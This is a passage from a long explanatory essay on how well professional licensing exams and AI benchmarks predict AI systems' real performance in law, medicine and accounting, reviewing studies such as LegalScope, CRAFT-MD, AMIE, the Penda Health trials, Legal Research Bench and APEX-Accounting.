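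Han and colleagues tested this with 14 models that also had scores on C-Eval, a general test in Chinese covering many subjects. Case scores correlated with C-Eval scores at 0.808 and with Chinese legal exam scores at 0.831. Without LLaMA 3.1 8B, the C-Eval correlation fell to −0.522, but the legal exam correlation fell only to 0.616. So the legal exam may measure something useful beyond general ability, though 13 models is a very small sample, and the matching of models to C-Eval scores was approximate.

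### How close the cases came to legal work

LegalScope's case prompts are closer to a lawyer's work than exam questions are, but they are still a written test. The facts come in a summary, with no client to interview and no file to read. The prompts contain everything the model needs, so they don't test whether it would notice that a page of the contract is missing, as a lawyer like Pruett often has to.

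Smith cites a few studies, collected in a review, in which short work samples predicted results in longer ones very well, with a typical correlation of 0.75 for one kind of test. The reviewers cautioned that comparing two similar tests may show only that they measure the same thing consistently, not that either predicts how someone does the job. Both parts of LegalScope ask a model to read a short text and write a short answer, so some of the 0.817 may come from that similarity.

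Even so, the prompts revealed a fault that a multiple-choice exam would have missed. One asked for a defence of a court's refusal to order a second expert appraisal in a medical negligence case. The model Qwen3 235B wrote that the original appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms, which the prompt had not mentioned. The answer got full marks for legal citation but 1 out of 4 for keeping to the facts.

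The marking is a more serious weakness. On exam answers, the AI marker's scores correlated at 0.910 with those of human reviewers. On the 28 models' answers to ten of the case prompts, its scores correlated at only 0.312 with those of two practising Chinese lawyers, whose agreement with each other was moderate to good. Averaging each model's scores across the ten answers raised the correlation to 0.703.

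The AI marker was a version of GPT-5.5. On the same ten prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 91.7 with the AI marker and 76.7 with the lawyers, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.8 and 82.5. GPT-5.5 High ranked first on the cases by the AI marker's scores and ninth by the lawyers'. The marker was not told which model had written an answer, but it may have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own.

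Despite this, exam and case scores were correlated at about 0.70 when people did all the marking. That is the best reason to take LegalScope's main result seriously, although it depends on only 80 exam questions and ten case prompts.

### A weaker result in medicine

Alaa and colleagues found a much weaker link when they compared exam questions with real patients. They used MedQA, the multiple-choice questions that Bedi and colleagues later altered. For each question whose answer was a drug or diagnosis, they found ten doctors' notes from a large academic medical centre whose plan for the patient included the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested whether seven models could reach the doctors' decisions.

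GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions but 28% on the patient notes. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam questions (54%) but higher on the notes (48%). Alaa and colleagues describe the overall correlation between exam and note scores as modest, but their published scores for the seven models give a correlation of about −0.06, which is close to zero.

They also checked whether a model did better on patients who matched the questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4's accuracy was 29% on those patients and 28% on all patients, while Llama 3's rose from 48% to 56%. For GPT-4, a correct answer to a question about a disease therefore barely helped predict whether it would recognise the disease in a patient's notes.

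Seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, and the comparison may have been unfair to them. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, and only the exam questions offered a choice of answers. Two patients who need the same drug may also have little else in common. Newer models may handle untidy notes better. The result is still a reason not to assume that LegalScope's correlation would hold in another profession, or with real records instead of summaries.

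### Checking what an AI test measures

Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to run checks like theirs on every medical test for AI and publish the results, without having to share patients' records. They would rank the tests by how well each one predicts performance with real patients, and developers would then use the best ones. Public tests built from medical exams are the usual choice at present, and 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years used them.

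Checks of this kind are uncommon in AI research generally. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. Of these papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to measure. Only 32.4% compared models with people, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The tests in 38.2% of the papers reused questions from existing sources, including human exams. Only 16% of the papers estimated the uncertainty of their results or used statistical tests to compare models.

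These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers only papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that AI companies use. But taking questions from a licensing exam can't supply the missing evidence, because the evidence behind the exam concerns people.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for a statistical way to separate a model's abilities from its test scores, using public results for a large collection of models on 19 reasoning tasks. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others. Kearns applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to find a few underlying qualities that could explain many scores. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared.

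Psychologists might call such a factor general intelligence in people. In these models it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine a model's size, so Kearns concluded that it largely reflected size. That fits LegalScope's finding that scores on American exam questions predicted performance on Chinese cases.

Kearns then built size into the statistical model. Three factors now accounted for most of the shared variation (41%, 36% and 14%), which is more useful for telling abilities apart. The new method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with less error on average than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The tasks included answering questions about a table of penguins, and none was a licensing exam.

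Kearns also explains why statistics developed for people may not work for AI models. Companies may release only models that did well in their own tests, so the available models are not a fair sample. These models also change far faster than human abilities do, so a link that holds among this year's models may not hold among next year's.

Sun and colleagues hope that measuring underlying abilities will eventually let hospitals predict which cases an AI system will get wrong, so that doctors need to check only the doubtful ones. That would require much better predictions than Kearns could make.

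### Ranking systems and stating a level

A law firm choosing between two AI systems only needs to know which is better. If one scores 85 on exam questions and the other 60, LegalScope gives the firm a good reason to prefer the one with 85. If the scores are 85 and 82, the firm should look for other evidence. But some people use an exam score to claim that a system has reached a certain level, such as being able to do a lawyer's work. A good ranking doesn't support that claim, just as ranking trainee pilots perfectly doesn't show whether any of them can land a plane.

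Pass marks are set with people in mind. The panel that set the standard for the new bar exam pictured a minimally qualified beginner and wasn't asked to consider machines. It could assume that the beginner had been to law school and could do various things the exam didn't test. A machine with the same score may lack any of those abilities.

LegalScope shows how much scores can depend on the marking rules. Han and colleagues revised their rules for the cases twice. On one set of 200 answers, the average was 76.8 under the first version, 56.3 under a stricter one and 71.3 under the final one. The models' similar averages on the exam questions (72.6) and the cases (73.0) therefore do not establish that they handled cases as well as exams. Stricter marking can lower every score while leaving the models in much the same order, and Han and colleagues did not mark any lawyers' answers for comparison,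 so 73 out of 100 does not mean "nearly three-quarters as good as a lawyer".

An overall score also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing exam, but that language models taking it sometimes chose options a doctor must never choose. A hospital would want to know about those answers even if the total was well above the pass mark.

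States do not license lawyers on the bar exam alone, and a machine that passes has not met the other requirements. Bar exam scores had almost no link with lawyers' ratings in Nevada, which is a fair criticism of the exam. But if the exam is a weak guide to lawyers' work, the other requirements matter more, so the thin evidence for people is not a reason to accept a machine's pass as evidence that it can do the job.

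Failing may also mean something different for a machine. Kane argues that a fail is stronger evidence than a pass, on the assumption that someone who cannot solve a simplified problem will struggle with a real one. In LegalScope, human reviewers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, a score of 45.6 on the exam questions, compared with 74.1 for Grok 4.5. Yet on the cases, the lawyers gave Qwen3.5-9B 75.0, slightly more than Grok 4.5's 72.9. The lawyers marked only ten case prompts, however, and the AI marker, which scored all 276, put Grok 4.5 ahead by 16 points. Lawyers would have to mark many more answers to settle which model is better at the cases.

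## AI systems that pass, given legal and medical work

Every prompt in LegalScope contained the facts the model needed. In practice, a lawyer or doctor has to get those facts from someone, find the relevant sources, explain the answer to a person who will act on it, and often keep track of a file that grows for months. Researchers have tested AI systems on all of this work. Many of the best-known studies used models from 2023 to 2025 that newer ones have surpassed, so they are a poor guide to current systems. A poor result can also come from the people using a system or from the design of the test.

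### Getting the facts

Doctors learn a great deal by questioning patients, which an exam question doesn't require. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one they finally accepted.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, into patient interviews. An AI model played each patient and answered questions in everyday language. The model under test asked questions until it was ready to give a diagnosis, and a third model checked the answer. Medical experts reviewed some of the conversations. GPT-4 did best of the four models in this test, which the researchers call CRAFT-MD.

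| What GPT-4 had to work from | Correct, choosing from four options | Correct, with no options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 scored 33 points lower without answer options, even when it had the whole case in front of it. That drop comes from the test, since anyone finds it easier to recognise a diagnosis than to think of one. Its score fell another 22 points when it had to interview the patient, and this drop had more to do with the system itself. If GPT-4 had collected the facts and then lost track of them, a summary of the conversation should have restored its score. But with answer options, the summary recovered only 4 of the 19 points lost by interviewing, and without them it recovered almost nothing.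 Most of the loss therefore came from facts that never came up, because GPT-4 didn't ask or the simulated patient didn't mention them.

In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, other researchers repeated the test with neurosurgery board questions. Accuracy again fell in conversation, and they note that gathering information is hard for people too.

By summer 2026 the best models could run a consultation better than practising doctors, at least with invented patients. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 simulated consultations in Polish. They compared eight doctors, three still in training, with four general models and with Doctorina, a product that gives language models instructions for running a consultation. Each had to decide what to ask and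 when to stop, then give a diagnosis, a plan for tests and a first treatment. Reviewing doctors rated the plans, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Matched the main diagnosis | Matched the main diagnosis or a listed alternative | Plan for tests | First treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
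| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 | 83.7 |

Six of the nine researchers work for a medical AI company, so they had an interest in Doctorina doing well against the doctors. They had less reason to favor the general models, one of which got better ratings than Doctorina for its plans. But reviewers assessed the general models and the doctors in different rounds, and an invented patient has exactly one right diagnosis, chosen in advance. The doctors did better than two of the four general models on the looser measure in the third column. Doctors are also used to examining people, which a simulated consultation doesn't allow.

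Nkansah and colleagues also checked whether a correct diagnosis went with good treatment. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 across the doctors and the AI systems. Multiple-choice medical exams often test diagnosis, but in these consultations a correct diagnosis was only weakly associated with good treatment.

The simulated patients in such studies are based on clear cases, but real people may start with something vague. Hua and colleagues wrote four short scripts in which a patient plays down the problem at first and reveals the danger later. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" but turns out to have diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which suggests a life-threatening complication. In July 2026 the researchers sent the scripts to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to resemble the companies' consumer chatbots.

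In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. A short instruction to ask first, correct unsafe plans and then say where to get care reduced this to 0 of 12. The early advice was therefore more a default that developers could change than a limit on what the models could do. The instruction improved the content of the questions less. In reply to the first message about vomiting, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. Four scripts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers chose them to show the problem.

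Law has less evidence of this kind. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal tests for AI measure the best a system can do, because lawyers have already put the facts in order and cut the irrelevant ones. People without a lawyer do not write that way, and about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve someone representing themselves. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which retired judges, who did not know who had written which claim, rated claims by laypeople below claims that lawyers drafted from the same facts. When Lou and Shin rewrote a sample of law exam questions to read as if laypeople had written them, the scores of all three models they tested fell.

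A chatbot that accepted the bakery owner's claim that the dealer had refused to deliver could answer his legal question correctly and still mislead him. Lou and Shin expect this gap to widen as models improve, citing 2025 research suggesting that training a model to reason makes it less willing to admit that facts are missing. The Polish consultations suggest the opposite for medicine, and nobody has run an equivalent comparison with lawyers. The closest is *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with both exam questions and requests for legal advice. Most of the strong models scored higher on the exam questions, and the researchers attribute this to the longer and more varied accounts that people give when they want advice.

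### Finding the law and citing it

In 2023 and 2024, lawyers worried most about AI systems that invented cases. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave false answers to 58% of questions about federal court cases, and Llama 2 to 88%. Legal publishers responded with tools that look up real documents before answering, and some advertised that their tools never made things up.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions, put them to GPT-4 and to legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained something incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other legal tools.

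These errors came from the systems, which can find a real case and misreport it. The error rate also depends on the questions, which Magesh and colleagues chose partly to expose weaknesses. A lawyer's everyday questions might produce fewer errors.

A year later, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage (Vals AI, *Industry Reports*). LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four finished within four points of one another and ahead of the lawyers on accuracy, with the legal products having almost no advantage over ChatGPT.

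The lawyers came from one American firm and had research experience. They got the same instructions as the AI products and could not use generative AI, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*. Some of the sample questions were close to look-ups, such as whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations. The biggest legal publishers' tools did not take part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* dates the testing to the first three weeks of July 2025. The result is good evidence that AI systems had by then caught up with lawyers on short questions with a definite answer.

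Vals AI then built a much harder test, described in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions based on new sets of facts. Each question took about four hours to prepare and came with a list of points that a correct answer must contain, 9.4 on average. The models had up to three hours per question to search the web and a database of court opinions, and could read and store what they found. An answer passed only if it made every required point and all its citations checked out.

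This is conjunctive scoring, which bar examiners rejected for their own exam. The alternative measure, which gives partial credit, works more like a bar exam. The choice between them makes an enormous difference:

| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
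| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (the lowest of 13) | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

If Opus 4.8 had an independent 85.4% chance of making each required point, it would make all of them only about 23% of the time. It did so 42.9% of the time, so its omissions must have been concentrated in the harder questions. Across all the models, about 41% of the failures missed at least one of the most important points, such as the central legal conclusion. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer made every point but included a citation that was invalid or did not lead to the authority named.

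The last column is the most relevant to licensing exams. Slightly older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had scored around 90% on multiple-choice bar questions. On these research questions, the best model working from memory gave a fully correct answer less than a tenth of the time. It scored 63% with partial credit, so its answers contained a fair amount of correct law, but not enough to rely on. Looking things up made up most of the difference, but more searching did not help further. Opus 4.8 took about 12 steps per question, the fewest of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and got 15.5% fully correct.

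GPT-5.4 marked the answers. On a sample, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of individual points, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another. It ranked a rival company's model first, so there is no sign that it favoured its own family of models. There is no score for lawyers to compare with the models' scores. A capable lawyer with three hours might also leave out one required point in nine, so the 42.9% result shows that the answers need checking, but not whether a lawyer's answers would need less checking.

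### Dealing with people

A correct answer helps only if someone understands it and acts on it. Andrew Bean, who led the review of AI tests in *Measuring what Matters*, studied this with colleagues at Oxford in a randomised study published in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public short medical scenarios and asked what condition might be involved and what the person should do. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

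The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. Hua and colleagues report that participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone were right about where to seek care in 56.3% of cases, and the people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%.

On the first question, the obstacle was the exchange between participants and models, not the models' knowledge. Participants often left out symptoms, and they did not always accept the right condition when a model suggested it. The models were also partly responsible, because they mostly answered from the information they were given, whereas a doctor expects patients to leave things out and asks about them. The participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, which may have made them less thorough than a person in pain. The models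 date from 2024, and a repeat with current ones could produce quite different results.

The same problem appears in the wording of advice. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a user tells a chatbot only that they feel dizzy. The chatbot should respond with a question or two, but it puts its questions at the end of a long answer, where a dizzy person may not reach them.

Tests of this kind can also create failures. One widely reported study found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health directed 51.6% of emergencies to less urgent care than they needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retested the finding with five leading models, using both the study's restrictive answer format and messages written as a patient might write them. The format affected the measured failures, so the 51.6% figure partly reflects the test format. The researchers also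 warn against concluding that natural conversation would correct the models' judgment.

Real patients have now used one of these systems. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) studied AMIE, a Google research system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. A hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it.

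None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, which is compatible with a true rate of stopped conversations of up to about 3%. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE had included it in its list of suggestions in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know whether AMIE or the clinic's staff had produced the work rated their diagnoses about equally and found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe their treatment plans were. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value.

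The comparison between AMIE and the doctors wasn't quite like for like, because the doctors could examine the patient and had read AMIE's transcript, which could make their diagnoses more like its own. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health problems, known pregnancies and people who could only use a phone. There was also no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE. Still, the contrast with the Oxford study is encouraging. People can tell an AI system what it needs to know when its developers have built it to ask. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal publication in October 2026, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Since 2025, Google has also tried a version that holds video consultations with actors and guides them through a physical examination, and evaluators rated it favourably.

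In the largest trials, AI systems have assisted clinicians. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. The first version, in 2024, ran only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made it run automatically.

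Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study.

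Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Most of them were from outside Penda, but three worked there and had helped write the earlier study. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

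Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so a benefit is hard to detect. A trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. The notes did improve, according to the expert reviewers. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

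The system's benefit was limited partly by how officers responded to its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice about the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Good advice can therefore have little effect if the person receiving it is busy or unconvinced.

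Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which the arrangement worked. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credited the tool with keeping her from sending the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool could not listen to the infant's chest, so its help depended on Njeri hearing the sound and writing it down.

### Working over a long record

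Lawyers also spend a lot of time working with documents they already have. In February 2025 Vals AI published its first comparison of AI tools with lawyers on such work, including summarising documents, answering questions about them and building a chronology. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, AI did better than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking changes to a contract) and at research in the American database of company filings. Vals AI found that the tools beat the lawyers on easy cases but fell short on complex ones that took more reasoning.

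Those results are almost two years old, but *Legal Research Bench* shows the same weakness in newer models. Some of its questions require the model to reconcile several authorities that may conflict. The models got 20.4% of these fully correct, compared with 29.9% of the rest, and every model showed this gap. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the number of required points and sources. Scores varied even more by subject. On average, the models got 44.2% of health law questions fully correct but 14.9% of family law questions, where the best model reached 24.4%.

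In medicine, the long record is a patient's history over many visits. GPT-4 did badly on the real patient notes that Alaa and colleagues collected. Google's researchers later adapted AMIE to manage care over several visits and consult clinical guidelines. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases, each spread over several visits with actors. Specialists judged its reasoning about treatment no worse than the doctors', and its plans more precise. The cases followed British guidelines, which suits a system that can look them up. An actor's history is also much tidier than ten years of notes by different doctors.

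### How much of the gap has closed

The systems look best in studies that also test practitioners and worst in studies that mark them against an ideal answer, so part of the apparent gap comes from expecting more of a machine than of a professional. The Polish doctors matched the main diagnosis in only 57% of cases, which on its own would have made them look unfit to practise.

In studies that included practitioners, AI systems have caught up most on well-defined, text-based work. They matched or beat lawyers on short research questions by mid-2025 and doctors on simulated consultations by summer 2026. In the Boston clinic, an older model roughly matched the doctors on diagnosis but produced less practical plans. AI systems remain unreliable at complete legal research. The best of the models released up to June 2026 left something out or cited badly more than half the time. Newer models may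 do better, but a lawyer who uses one still has to check the answer.

There is least evidence on the outcomes that clients and patients care about. None of these legal tests followed clients to see whether the advice held up. The Kenyan trial followed patients, but it tested an assistant for clinicians that ran on a 2024 model. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a study of AI in real online consultations that Google is now working on with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

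## Accounting: licence holders and AI systems on the same tasks

Half the marks in most sections of the CPA exam come from simulated accounting work, so the exam is closer to the job than a purely multiple-choice test. Researchers still know little about whether people who do well on the exam become better accountants. In 2026, an AI system did far better than licensed accountants on the same tasks.

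### What the simulations ask

Each section of the exam starts with multiple-choice questions and ends with simulations. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Learn what to study for the CPA Exam* (2025), the financial reporting section has 50 multiple-choice questions and seven simulations. If questions of the same type carry equal weight, one simulation counts for about as much as seven multiple-choice questions.

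In one retired simulation, candidates must find errors in a company's financial statement balances and correct them with adjusting entries, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Retired task-based simulation from the FAR Section of the Uniform CPA Examination* (2025). The national association of state accountancy boards (NASBA) estimates in *A Look Inside Retired FAR Simulations* that the simulation takes 20 to 30 minutes.

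In an invented example, a bakery pays $12,000 on 1 November for a year's insurance and records it all as an expense. By 31 December it has used two months of cover, so only $2,000 is an expense. The other $10,000 is an asset because it paid for cover the bakery hasn't used yet. The candidate has to move that $10,000 from the expense account to the asset account.

A simulation would include the insurance policy in its exhibits, but an accountant at a real bakery may see only a $12,000 payment to an unfamiliar name and must find out what it was for before she can tell that anything is wrong.

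If each of the seven simulations had a reliability of 0.15, the figure assumed earlier for a performance task, their combined score would have a reliability of about 0.55. That is too low for a consistent score, so the exam still depends on its multiple-choice questions for much of its consistency.

### Whether better candidates become better accountants

Researchers have matched doctors' exam scores with patients' deaths, but similar work on accountants is hard. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, had data on how many of a university's candidates passed all four sections of the exam at one sitting and how many failed all four, but not on individual scores. Also, the quality of an audit, an independent check of a company's accounts, depends on the client's managers and the threat of lawsuits as well as on the auditor.

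Studies linking accountants' exam scores to the quality of their audits seem to be scarce. Much of the research on CPA licensing is about education instead. States used to require 120 credit hours of college, or about four years. Florida began requiring 150 hours in 1983, and every other state eventually followed. The extra 30 hours did not have to be in accounting.

Barrios compared universities in states that had adopted the rule with universities in states that had not yet, using exam data from 1984 to 2004. The rule cut the number of first-time candidates by about 15%. In the year before it took effect, the number rose by 21%, presumably because students hurried to avoid it.

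The drop included strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who failed all four sections at one sitting fell by 14%, and the number who passed all four fell by 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. The exam would have kept most of the weak candidates out anyway, so losing them made little difference to the profession, but losing the strong ones meant fewer capable accountants.

Barrios used the online résumés of more than 17,000 CPAs in 11 states to test whether the extra schooling produced better accountants. CPAs who had needed 150 hours were promoted no faster, became partners no sooner and stayed at their firms no longer than those who had not. They left public accounting (working for firms that serve outside clients) at about the same rate, and the job descriptions on their résumés were no more complex.

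Promotion is an imperfect measure of good work, and people choose what to put on a résumé. But accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster, so the data were good enough to show some differences. Barrios also found that promotion and tenure were related to audit quality at the state level.

Both groups had passed the exam, so the study tests the effect of an extra year of school, not of the exam. Their careers may have looked alike because the exam already held everyone to the same standard, leaving the extra year little to add. The careers would also have looked alike if neither the exam nor the extra year made any difference, and the results fit both explanations.

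*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the decline in new candidates under the rule was 13% greater among minority candidates, and linked the difference to family income and financial aid.

States have since begun to drop the requirement for a fifth year of college. In 2025 NASBA and the American Institute of CPAs added a route to their model law for candidates with a bachelor's degree, two years of work and a pass on the exam (Liger-Burton 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). The older routes require more study but only one year of work.

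Going Concern's *These Are the Ten States Where CPA Licensure Rules Changed* covers the states whose new rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and says California, Indiana and Illinois will follow in January 2027. When North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, signed its law, he said the cost and time of the extra education had deterred many students, according to Accounting Today's *North Carolina signs licensure changes bill into law*. Accounting Today's *West Virginia, Nebraska adopt licensure changes* describes those two states as the latest of dozens to do so. Florida, which introduced the 150-hour rule, was among the states that had not passed such a law by about May 2026, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths*.

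Researchers will eventually be able to compare accountants who had a fifth year of study with those who had a second year of work instead. But since every route requires the exam, the comparison won't show what the exam adds.

### From passing the exam to keeping the books

On 13 April 2023, Accounting Today gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, a practice CPA exam. It failed all four sections, scoring between 35% and 48%, according to Financial Planning's *We had ChatGPT take the CPA exam — and it failed*. Less than six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT4 Passes the CPA Exam, But It’s Not Yet an Accountant* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had passed the CPA exam and three other accounting exams with an average score of 85.1%.

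That result covered less of the CPA exam than the headline implied. The test used only multiple-choice questions, mostly from exam preparation courses, and left out the simulations. GPT-4 alone averaged about 70% across the four exams. It passed every section of the CPA exam only after the researchers showed it ten sample questions and let it use a calculator and search the web. These percentages also can't be compared directly with the real exam's pass mark, which is a scaled score.

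Keeping a company's books was much harder for AI systems. To "close" the books each month, accountants match the company's records against bank statements, check that each payment is in the right account, and correct mistakes before producing the month's figures. In 2025 the software company Penrose had AI models close the books using a year of data from a real software company, and compared the results with a CPA's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

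The models' errors accumulated because each month starts with the previous month's balances, so a mistake remains until someone finds it. If the models had drifted by 1% a month, they would have been about 12% off after a year. A gap of more than 15% suggests that they also made worse mistakes in later months. An exam can't reveal this problem because each simulation starts with new records, so an error in one does not affect the next.

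AI systems were already useful to accountants who checked the systems' work. A study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT found that accountants using generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster (described in Murray 2025).

Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* found that leading AI models also did better than outsourced accountants at one narrow part of bookkeeping, deciding which account each transaction belongs in. The test used 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants decided the right answers, but Digits sells accounting software and says its own product has led every such test it has run.

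### A harder test of the monthly close

In July 2026 Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create material for training and testing AI, released a test built with Ramp, a finance software company. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. The AI system gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself, usually seven or eight. Accountants wrote the tasks and, for each one, about 14 points that a good answer must contain.

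One sample task concerns a law firm that sometimes pays costs on a client's behalf and recovers them later. The system has to check whether the firm recorded these costs as assets. Muse Spark 1.1, one of the best models on the test, compared the ledger for these costs with the main accounts, found that both showed zero, and concluded that the accounts needed no correction. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as ordinary expenses, so the zero balances were wrong. The model had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover those fees. It met 11 of the 24 required points.

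Claude Fable 5 did best across the whole test, meeting 56.4% of the points. Very few answers were completely right. When each model tried every task eight times, Muse Spark 1.1 got the most tasks fully right at least once, at 21.5%. No model got more than 2.6% fully right all eight times.

Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Depending on the model, 59% to 79% of the failures came from faulty reasoning, and none came from misusing the software. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

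The models scored lower on these tasks than they would on a typical sample of accounting work, because Mercor chose tasks on which three leading models had done badly. Scores also depended on the computing budget. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the points with $1 per task and 55.2% with $50.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best score had risen to 71.5% by late November 2026, on a version of the test cut to 100 tasks. The top models still completed only a small share of the tasks on their first try, and Mercor thought they could not yet reliably close the books.

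### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

To find out how well accountants would do on these tasks, Mercor hired 12 CPAs with an average of about five and a half years' experience and gave them simplified versions. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 1 October 2026) reports the results. The accountants worked without AI on four month-end closes. For each one, they had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and produce a table.

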